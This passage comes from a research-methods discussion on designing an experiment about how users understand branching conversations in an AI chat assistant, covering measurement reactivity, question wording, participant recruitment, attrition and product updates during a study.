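Asking whether the assistant knows about the eight guests reminds the participant that it might not, and that possibility is what the experiment is about. The participant may then check the recipe more carefully than they would at home. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, a review of how ratings alter people's performance, argues that ratings presumably have this effect by drawing attention to information people would otherwise ignore.

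Health research suggests that such effects can be small. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 trials that compared people who answered questions with people who didn't. Questions changed behavior by an average of 0.06 standard deviations, and the six trials with preregistered protocols showed no effect. But most of the newly added trials measured behavior weeks or months later. In the dinner task, the recipe appears seconds after the questions, so the effect could be much larger.

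A simple solution is to ask only half the participants in each interface group the questions. *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* reviews a similar method, the Solomon four-group design, which researchers use to check whether an assessment itself biases a trial. The answers show what users believe, and the participants who aren't asked show how users behave without a reminder. If both halves behave alike, the researchers can pool them. With 121 people in each of the four groups, the experiment needs 484, more than the average of about 309 in the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

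The wording of the questions can also affect how people perform. *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* (Double and Birney, 2019) found that the word "confident" changed people's performance even in a rating unrelated to the task, and that rewording the question removed the effect. Asking "How likely is it that the assistant has this?" avoids the word. *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* (Double and Birney, 2024) also found that people decided less accurately when they had to judge their confidence at the same time, so the dinner questions should come before the recipe rather than alongside it.

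Thinking aloud can change behavior too. Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people talk while making the food judgments, and eight preferred the photos. This matched the prediction experiment but differed from the results for people who made the same decisions in silence. The researchers suspect that talking made participants think harder about the explanations. A think-aloud session could show why someone misunderstands a branch, but it would not reliably show how often users check an answer.

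The trip task has a similar weakness, because participants reach it after the wrong answer about dessert. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) modeled how people revise their expectations of an AI and predicted that a wrong answer to an easy question would lower their expectations for a harder one, while a right answer would barely raise them. Participants who notice that the mousse serves six may therefore distrust a correct trip plan. The researchers can still compare interfaces on the trip task, but its under-reliance rate may be higher than in everyday use.

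### Experts and novices

Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used laypeople or crowd workers, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise. Novices are easier to recruit in large numbers, but many may never have opened a branch. Their answers would show how newcomers interpret the interface rather than what regular users have learned.

Recruiting AI experts wouldn't solve this, as the CanvasConvo participant P23 showed. It is more useful to separate people who already use branches in that product from people who don't, and to randomize the display within each set. Questions about general AI knowledge can go in the questionnaire at the end, where they can't prompt participants to think about context. The 121 participants per group are enough for the overall comparison, but testing whether a display helps newcomers more than regular users would take a considerably larger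 study.

### One session or several weeks

A single session is easy to control, but it tests people while the conversation is fresh in their minds. Raees and Papangelis found that most research measured one-off interactions and few studies followed how reliance changes with experience. Researchers could invite participants back a week later, ask about the same dessert branch before showing it again, and give them a new task. Comparing the two sessions would show whether people had learned the rule or had only become more confident in a wrong one.

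Some people won't return for the second session. Hickey and colleagues advise dividing the required number by the share expected to stay. If 20% drop out, each group needs 121 ÷ 0.8, or 152 people. This works only if those who leave are similar to those who stay. If people who find branches confusing are more likely to drop out, the second session's results will make the interface look better than it is.

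### When the product changes during the study

A user's wrong belief about a product can become right when the product changes. O'Brien and colleagues note that whether ChatGPT could run a user's code depended on the date and the subscription. OpenAI introduced the feature in 2023 as an option for paying users and later turned it on by default. An update to memory or compaction could also change the correct answers about a branch, and researchers testing users' beliefs might not hear about it.

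Researchers who run the experiment on their own software can keep the model and inheritance rule fixed, but they learn less about the products people use every day. If they use a commercial product, they should record each participant's subscription, settings and app version, and repeat the codeword test every day. They should also recruit for all the groups throughout the study. If everyone with a display took part after an update, the researchers could mistake the update's effect for the display's.

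The researchers then score each answer against what the product did that day. A participant who learned the rule in the first week may give the same answer in the third week, after an update has made it wrong. Because that belief is out of date, the remedy is to announce the change rather than explain branches better.
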